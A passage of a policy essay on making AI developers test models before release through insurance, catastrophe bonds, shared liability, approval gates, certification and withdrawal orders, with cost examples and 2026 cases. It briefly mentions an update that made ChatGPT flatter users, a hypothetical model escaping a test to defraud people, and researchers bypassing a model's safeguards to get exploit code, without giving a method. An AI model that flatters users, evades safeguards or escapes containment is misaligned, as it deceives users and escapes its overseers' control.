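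Weil accepts this limit. An insurer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe is judgment-proof too, and has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about losses it couldn't cover. The proposal would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. Weil also expects ordinary cover to reduce extreme risks indirectly, because precautions such as tighter containment during tests prevent both small and large accidents.

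### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposed that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return, the coupon, for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happens, the separate company uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and investors lose that amount. The main buyers would be hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risks.

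The bond's coupon would have a fixed part and a surcharge based on an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Nobody has built such a score yet. Without it, the bond would be another flat premium, because investors rather than the developer lose the money in a catastrophe.

The bond also needs a trigger for releasing the money. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker but might not correspond to real harm. A third option is to release the money when industry-wide AI losses pass a threshold. This avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but spreads the cost of one developer's mistake among all developers. Under the proposed combination, a technical event would freeze the money and a court would later decide whether to release it.

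AI Frontiers guesses that investors might expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could hold $350 million to $500 million, at most a tenth of the $5 billion loss in the shared example. A $10 million coupon is also too small to change how much a developer tests. With one release a year, a developer paying that much for an untested model is only just at the point where extra testing begins to save money, even if the coupon tracks testing perfectly.

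According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At $3 billion, each of the five developers would pay at least $60 million a year. A coupon that fully tracked testing would then justify $17.9 million of extra testing, more than the respin does.

Because investors can trade the bonds, the price would give the public a rough running estimate of how dangerous investors think AI is. Investors in past catastrophe bonds have usually wanted a return equal to the expected loss plus two to five times that amount. A 12% coupon could therefore mean that they expect to lose 4% a year, or that they expect to lose only 2% but are very unsure. They might also demand a higher return because an AI disaster would probably hit their technology shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that a bond nobody wants would be a warning that the risk is higher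 than developers assume, but investors might equally avoid it because they distrust the trigger or the safety score.

### Sharing losses beyond one company's means

Developers could also insure each other. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares. The aim is to give competitors a financial reason to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common precautions. They would get an exemption from competition law if they needed one.

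Suppose five developers each have $1 billion to lose, and one releases a flawed model that might do $5 billion of harm. Its expected cost is $8 million, the same as without the scheme, so it still has no reason to do extra testing. The other four now each face an expected cost of $8 million too. None of the five would find it worthwhile to pay for the testing alone, but together they face the full $40 million. The scheme therefore works only if competitors can inspect each other's testing and bargain over it, but they have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

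Friedman suggests basing developers' shares on computing power, the number of a model's parameters, and revenue from AI. These measure a developer's size and only weakly reflect how carefully it tests. Shares based on them, like cyber premiums based on revenue, would encourage a developer to do less but not to test more. Friedman also points out that the scheme has no effect if courts rarely find the first developer liable.

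The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 after insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. Each nuclear plant operator buys a layer of private insurance. If an accident costs more than this covers, every operator must contribute to a second layer. The federal government backs both layers, and the Act limits the industry's total liability. CSIS prefers this to the US scheme for terrorism insurance, which a group of insurers, brokers and AI researchers criticised in July 2026 as a subsidy that encourages risk-taking. The same group sketched an AI version of Price-Anderson with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

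That version could weaken the incentive for a rich developer. In the shared example, private insurance would pay the first $500 million of a $5 billion loss, and five developers would split the rest equally, paying $900 million each. The developer at fault would then have an E of $11.2 million, even if its premium perfectly reflected its testing, and would do no extra testing. Without the scheme, a developer that could pay the whole $5 billion would have spent $11.6 million on it.

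Friedman's main safeguard against this is to make the developer at fault pay everything it can before the others contribute anything. If lawmakers don't want to bankrupt a company with valuable safety expertise, they could treat the others' contributions as a loan that it must repay.

An AI scheme would also need a much clearer trigger than a nuclear one. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, so an accident is easy to identify. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. It cites the drug company Merck, which spent years arguing with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. They settled the $1.4 billion dispute in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest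 court was due to hear it.

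## Approval before release

A government can make inadequate testing expensive by creating an approval gate, a rule that a developer may not release a model until an examiner has passed it. If the examiner refuses, the developer has to fix the model and apply again, and it earns nothing from that model in the meantime. No other legal rule copies the delay of a respin so closely. The loss arrives within months and falls on the company that decided how much to test, and the government doesn't have to wait for an accident, a lawsuit or a willing insurer to impose it.

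### How a gate works

Lawmakers have to decide which models need approval. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US government, would cover a developer only if it trains models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt small companies, even one with a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on a model's abilities may make more sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

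The developer then submits its evidence. Under Anthropic's proposals, an independent evaluator would see an unredacted report on model risks, use the company's most capable models, and ask the company questions.

The examiner also needs a standard for approval. A list of tests with minimum scores is predictable, but developers can train their models to pass those tests. A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable is harder to game, but also harder for a developer to plan for or to challenge in court.

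After a refusal, the examiner has to decide how much to recheck. Rechecking only the part that failed is quick but may miss faults that the repair introduced. Repeating the whole review would catch more of them, but a small fault would then require as much rechecking as a large one.

### What a refusal is worth

In the shared example, suppose a review catches half of all flawed models and a refusal delays the release by two months. If each month of delay costs the developer $40 million, the expected private cost (E) of a flawed model is 0.5 × 2 × $40 million = $40 million. That equals the cost of the respin, so the developer spends $11.6 million on extra testing and submits a model with a 25% chance of a flaw. Unlike a fine, a refusal keeps the flawed model away from the public, so the chance that the submitted model is flawed and passes the first review is 12.5%.

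These results depend heavily on the design of the review.

| Review | E | Extra testing | Chance of a flaw at submission | Chance a flaw gets past the first review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half of flawed models; refusal costs two months | $40m | $11.6m | 25% | 12.5% |
| The same, but also refuses one sound model in five | $24m | $6.5m | 42% | 21% |
| Catches half of flawed models; refusal costs one week | $5m | $0 | 80% | 40% |
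| A formality that catches one flawed model in 20 | $4m | $0 | 80% | 76% |
| A two-month wait for every model, with no refusals | $0 | $0 | 80% | 80% |

If the review is a formality, the developer can submit an untested model and expect to lose very little. With a two-month delay, extra testing is worthwhile only if the review catches at least about 16% of flawed models.

A fixed wait for everyone is worse still, because it costs the developer $80 million whether the model is sound or flawed, so testing saves the developer no money. Even a 30-day wait costs about as much as the respin and adds nothing to E, unless the developer would have spent those days on its own final checks anyway.

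Quick resubmission also gives the developer less reason to look for faults before submitting, if a refusal delays the release by only a week. The public still benefits because the review catches half of the faults, but the examiner's staff end up doing work that the developer should have done.

A gate does have one advantage over a fixed fine. A delay costs more when the release is worth more, which is also when developers are more tempted to release early. If a month's delay cost $400 million, a review that caught only one flawed model in 20 would still produce an E of $40 million, but each wrongful refusal would also cost ten times as much.

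### Evidence from drug review

The longest-running test of such a system is the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. A company submits the results of its laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months for a priority drug. If the FDA refuses, it sends a letter listing what is wrong. The company then has a year to respond before the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn. The FDA aims to review a minor resubmission in two months and a major one in six.

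In practice a refusal delays a drug much longer than that. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues, 2014) examined 302 first applications from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. Of the 151 it refused, 71 eventually won approval, with a median delay of 435 days. Drug companies therefore face a longer delay than most respins cause, yet half of their applications were still refused at first.

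Some of those drugs didn't work well enough, and more careful testing couldn't have changed that. But others failed for reasons that better trials might have removed, such as uncertainty about the right dose. It is also hard to tell how much testing companies do because they fear refusal, since the FDA won't consider an application without trials. Drug review both requires a minimum amount of testing and penalizes failure, and an AI gate could do the same.

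The best-known success of American drug review is keeping thalidomide off the market. From 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked the drug's US distributor for better safety data. While she held up the application, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

The harm from delay is less visible because patients rarely know which drug would have helped them. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. The law probably didn't cause the whole fall, since new drugs also became rarer in Britain.

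Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. Reviews became much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. By those estimates, the old delays had done more harm than good.

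However, deadlines may carry their own risk. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be later withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, hiring more reviewers is a safer way to shorten a review than setting a tighter deadline.

An approval process for AI releases would have to work faster than the FDA's. A drug can keep selling for a decade under patent, so a company that loses a year to review still has most of its sales ahead. A rival's newer model may overtake an AI model within months, so a 435-day delay could amount to a permanent ban.

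### Approving updates in advance

Most drugs stay the same after approval, but developers keep changing their models. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already update their models' parameters almost weekly. If each update needed a new review, developers would either stop fixing small faults or wait months to fix them.

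The FDA has dealt with this problem for medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in a brain scan. Under a 2022 law, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the expected changes, how the maker will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and an assessment of the risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Any other significant change needs a new submission.

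A developer of a general-purpose model could use a similar plan. It might cover edits to the system prompt, new filters and further safety training, with a fixed set of tests for each. Publishing the model's parameters or giving it much more freedom to act would need new approval. The line between changes the plan covers and changes that need approval could use wording from Anthropic's framework, which would require a new public account of a model's testing when the model is materially more capable in a listed area of risk or its safeguards are materially weaker.

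The comparison is limited because a small change to a general-purpose model can affect behaviour that nobody thought to test, while a stroke detector does one task and its maker can measure how often it is right. The GPT-4o update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users would probably have met the terms of such a plan.

### The voluntary review in the United States

Federal testing of AI models began as a voluntary arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that developers choose to share. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements in May.

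President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public release might come later. TechTarget reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. In the shared example, the reduction to 30 days saved a developer up to $80 million per release.

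The order doesn't set a pass mark or let anyone refuse a model, and it rules out using this review as a basis for mandatory licensing. On paper, a flawed model leaves its developer no worse off than a sound one. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and other developers could no longer be sure that government requests were voluntary.

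On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it did so at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

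At the shared example's $40 million a month, those 12 days would have cost about $16 million if the limited release earned nothing. But the government did not publish any fault OpenAI had to fix or any standard the model had to meet, so OpenAI could not have known what extra testing would have shortened the wait. This case is much closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

The administration has since done little to make its expectations clear. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of its hacking tests, but a White House official didn't immediately say what it would measure or how it would report the results. A day later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish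 the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a separate agreement that relies on outside auditors. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A developer could keep this promise and release several models before any audit ended.

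### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the Act's rules, before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system. That category includes software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

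In most cases the company carries out the assessment itself, so nobody else can refuse approval. Outside examiners, known as notified bodies, mainly check AI in products that already needed an outside check, and some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. As with the FDA's plans, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its maker described in the first one.

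General-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a safety report on each new high-risk model around the time of release, but they don't have to wait for an answer.

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical pass marks. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the ones it should answer. A limit on wrong refusals makes sense for any approval test, because otherwise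 a developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

Much of the Chinese review concerns political content, so it is weak evidence of how well a gate would find dangerous abilities. But it shows how resubmission can work for AI. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked its peers what might be wrong, guessed at what to change, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. That delay was as long as a respin, but a developer that isn't told why its model failed can't easily tell what to test next time.

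### A power to block or a voluntary check

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces a framework that calls for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases, which would give them more power than the US government's voluntary review does. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

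An agency could act if a developer hadn't completed the required reports, if the independent evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more covered models until the problem is corrected. Anthropic presents these powers as options and says a government could start with lighter ones.

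Under the proposal, a flawed model could be on sale before the agency objected, because developers would publish a model's test results when they release it and a full risk report every six months. The developer's main loss would be a delay to its next model. That could still be a strong reason to test, but the delay would be harder to predict than a refusal of the flawed model itself.

OpenAI has proposed a weaker plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan's evaluator couldn't block a release, and policymakers would still have to build most of the institutions the plan depends on.

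A month before the executive order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president had no clear legal authority to make developers submit their models. The strongest candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, but they thought none of the powers it grants covered compelled disclosure of a model.

They proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with each model that had significantly new abilities, so that possible victims of attacks could prepare. If CAISI found that the model could break into important systems, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others strengthen their defences. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step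 attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

Ball and Frazier expect developers to cooperate to avoid being blamed for an attack after skipping a federal test, and because a voluntary system may prevent a compulsory one. Both incentives are real, but neither depends much on how well the developer tested. A short warning period can reduce the harm from a flawed release, but it is a weak forcing function because a developer with a badly tested model waits no longer than anyone else.

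### Free speech and political pressure

Requiring approval before an AI release in the United States could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it occurs. In the 1990s a federal trial court agreed with the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that a licence requirement for his encryption program was a prior restraint. The case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

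Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people create with it, but not its weights, the numerical parameters that the developer trains. They still expect that a carefully written approval law could survive. If courts treated it as a restraint on speech, it would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
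- a prompt decision
- a right to challenge the decision in court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

A law that targeted particular content, such as instructions for making biological weapons, might face a stricter test. The government would have to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would need to pass a new law, since courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power under an old one. They worry that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. However, these legal safeguards overlap with good design, because a developer can only test towards a standard it can read, and delays to sound releases stay short only if decisions are prompt. If the current US review became compulsory, developers probably couldn't test towards its standard, which is secret.

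Secrecy also makes a gate easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, imagines an administration giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other. A president could also delay one company's model and approve a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The Center presents no evidence that either has happened, but it points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts when it restricted the company's models.

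The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to block releases, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, also published a call for Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to go to court before imposing a remedy, and should act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

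Those limits protect developers from political pressure, but they delay the cost and make it less certain. If the agency in the shared example won only half its cases, E would fall from $40 million to $20 million, and extra testing from $11.6 million to $4.7 million. Anthropic's proposal allows for faster court proceedings, or temporary orders that expire unless a judge confirms them, when a catastrophe seems imminent.

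Others object to the effect on innovation. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* predicts that arbitrary, unexplained controls will make companies delay useful new models. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that businesses relying on those models would have to wait too. The history of drug review supports the general concern, but it also suggests that a well-staffed examiner can greatly reduce the delay.

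### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

Ball's 2025 paper proposes replacing government approval with private certification. A government commission would license several organisations, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one, which would audit it every year. In return, the developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, was grossly negligent, or broke the certifier's rules.

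Immunity is meant to persuade developers to join. Ball also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to control misuse of a technology with so many purposes. Victims of fraud can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a phone. Trials would let judges and juries without technical expertise set safety standards, and only about half of the money defendants pay reaches the victims. Developers would still be liable for their own accidents, such as a model that escaped from a test and defrauded people.

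The amount of testing developers would accept in this trade depends on how much they expect to pay in damages. Suppose all the harm in the shared example comes from misuse. Under a negligence rule with damages paid after six years, a developer does no extra testing and expects to pay $6.8 million. It would therefore accept a certificate that required up to $6.8 million of testing. Testing at that limit would reduce the chance of a flaw from 80% to about 41%, so the trade would improve on a weak liability rule.

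Under strict liability with immediate payment, testing and damages together cost the developer $21.6 million. A certifier could require the developer to spend that much on testing in return for immunity, which would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 9%. But if a lenient certifier required only $2 million of testing, the developer would save nearly $20 million by choosing it, and the chance of a flaw would be 65%, compared with 25% under strict liability without immunity.

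Certification can be offered without immunity. Anthropic wants governments to explore licensing independent evaluators, but says that complying with a federal scheme should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. This would keep whatever pressure lawsuits already put on developers. But developers would have little reason to volunteer for evaluation, so the law would have to require it.

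### Who chooses the examiner

A developer that can choose its examiner has a reason to choose a lenient one. Weil made this objection when he argued for insurers instead of paid certifiers, and Anthropic calls the same danger "evaluator shopping". If the developer in the shared example switches from an examiner that catches half of flawed models to one that catches a tenth, E falls from $40 million to $8 million and the developer stops the extra testing.

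Ball's main answer is that the government would audit the certifiers and could take away the licence of one that ignored violations. That might deter obvious favouritism, but a certifier could still compete for customers by asking easy questions. The government might also struggle to tell a weak audit from a good one, since even METR's reviewers often couldn't determine whether a developer's testing was adequate.

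*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives better evidence of what works. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Later they also rewarded auditors for accuracy.

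Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants themselves polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than an assessment of the risk from an AI model.

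Anthropic's framework includes similar ideas. A government agency could rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay them. The company also says a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. Under the agreement with the White House, by contrast, each of the six companies will hire its own auditor.

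## Orders to withdraw a released model

Even a good examiner will approve some flawed models, and many releases never go through an examiner. A government can still issue a withdrawal order after release, a binding demand to take the model out of use until the developer has fixed it. This is the AI counterpart of a product recall, and its cost to the developer depends on what the order requires.

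| Action | What customers use in the meantime | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The same model with a new filter, instruction or further training | Some engineers' time |
| Rollback | The previous version | Some engineers' time and the update |
| Suspension | An older model, a rival's model or nothing | Sales until the suspension ends, whether or not anything has changed |
| Full withdrawal | An older model, a rival's model or nothing | Sales until an examiner has verified the fix |

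If the law only tells a developer to remedy the fault, the developer will usually choose a patch.

### Recalls that end in a software update

A recall can cost a manufacturer little when a software update is enough to carry it out. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had reviewed 956 crashes and was concerned that Tesla's Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla sent the cars a software update over the air, so it didn't have to replace any parts and owners didn't have to visit a garage. It could also keep selling cars with the new software. Two months later Tesla recalled 2.2 million cars because some warning lights were too small, and fixed those with an over-the-air update too.

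General Motors recalled about 142,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars in 2020 and 2021 because their batteries could catch fire. Replacing batteries cost roughly $2 billion, or $14,000 per car, and GM largely stopped making the Bolt for seven months. The expense and the halt in production resemble those of a chip respin, except that the battery supplier, LG, agreed to pay $1.9 billion of the cost.

US law treats all of these as safety recalls. Software updates benefit the public because they reach nearly every car within weeks, whereas owners never bring in roughly a third of the cars that need a physical repair. But a recall this cheap gives a manufacturer little reason to test longer before selling the car.

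The first fix may also be inadequate. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot update had worked, because some updated cars had crashed. Drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off.

An order to withdraw a model resembles a chip respin only if the model stays off the market until someone has verified the fix. Otherwise, the developer can release a patch within hours and keep selling it.

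### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest case so far lasted nearly three weeks and involved Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later the US Commerce Department restricted both under export-control law, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern.

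Anthropic had received informal warnings. 9to5Mac relays an Axios report that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

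The administration was concerned that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed no danger unique to the new models, since eight other models had produced the same exploit code in its tests. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

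Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts also wanted the order reversed. But the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" the bypass and that the matter was easy to resolve. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the department lifted controls it had never explained.

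On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again to customers worldwide from 1 July.

### The fix and its price

To make the models available again, Anthropic trained a new filter, or classifier. The company says the filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

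Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a figure. The nearest available figure is Anthropic's estimate that, before the change, fewer than 5% of sessions had fallen back to another model (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found coding more restricted after the model's return and could no longer get answers to basic biology questions. The fix therefore made the model less useful to some customers, but nobody has measured by how much.

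Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of lost revenue either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. The withdrawal doesn't readily explain the slowdown, because the suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when growth was faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to weaker models, strong competition and customers' dislike of Fable 5's data-retention rules.

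These figures can't rule out a moderate loss, because growth on this scale would have hidden it. If the withdrawal had cost $30 million a week, the total would have been about $81 million, or 0.7% of the second quarter's revenue.

The order may have affected Anthropic more through investors than through lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its main revenue forecast unchanged after the order, partly because Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on models that the order didn't cover. But it lowered its estimate of the chance of a public share sale by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also cut its pessimistic estimate of the company's later market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's estimates, and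 Anthropic priced its shares in November 2026, slightly earlier than forecast.

Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that similar measures could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also mentions possible "material revenue losses" in a passage about a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

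### What the episode reveals about incentives

The June order had several features of a good forcing function. It took effect within hours of the government's decision, the loss fell on the company that had decided when to release, and nobody had to be hurt first. Anthropic also changed its behaviour by promising the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, setting up a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock, and inviting outside researchers to submit new bypasses.

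It is much harder to say that the order rewards testing before release. Anthropic says that it, outside organisations and the US and UK governments had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The order gives developers a reason to test more if another thousand hours would have found Amazon's technique, but more testing would not have helped if Anthropic could have found the technique and reasonably dismissed it as minor. The government published neither its evidence nor its standard, so other developers can't tell which case applies. In Sacks's version, the withdrawal would be a penalty for refusing a repair, which would create a different incentive.

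Politics may also have influenced the order. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months over military uses of its models, and that a federal judge had found that earlier Pentagon measures appeared designed to punish the company. This doesn't prove that the June order had the same purpose. But a developer that expects orders to depend on its relations with the government will spend money on those relations, and testing will matter less.

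The form of the order also gave developers an odd incentive to verify users' nationality, since a company that could do so might have kept serving US citizens and lost far less. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need such checks. Such checks would reduce a developer's losses from a future order without making any model safer.

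### A voluntary rollback

OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 without any government involvement. ChatGPT users returned to the previous version with hardly any interruption, so OpenAI kept its subscribers and still had a product to sell them.

OpenAI said the fault arose because it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These tend to favour agreeable answers, and using them had weakened another training signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery. It promised to add such tests, to treat serious behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch, and to try some updates first with volunteers.

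The direct cost alone would not give a developer in this position a reason to test more, but embarrassment seems to have been one. Other developers could also learn from the incident because OpenAI had said what went wrong, whereas they could learn little about what to test from the much more expensive withdrawal in June. But OpenAI chose its own remedy, and nobody outside the company had to confirm that it worked.

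### Recall duties in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell the businesses that distribute or use the system. National authorities can order the same measures and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the provider fails to act, the authorities can ban or withdraw the system.

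These duties have the same weakness as vehicle recalls, because a provider that can correct the system with an update normally doesn't have to take it off the market. They also don't apply until the high-risk rules do, in December 2027 for most systems.

The European Commission has been able to use similar powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. It can fine a developer that refuses. This procedure gives developers much more warning than Anthropic had in June, so a developer will usually be able to negotiate a patch before it loses any sales.

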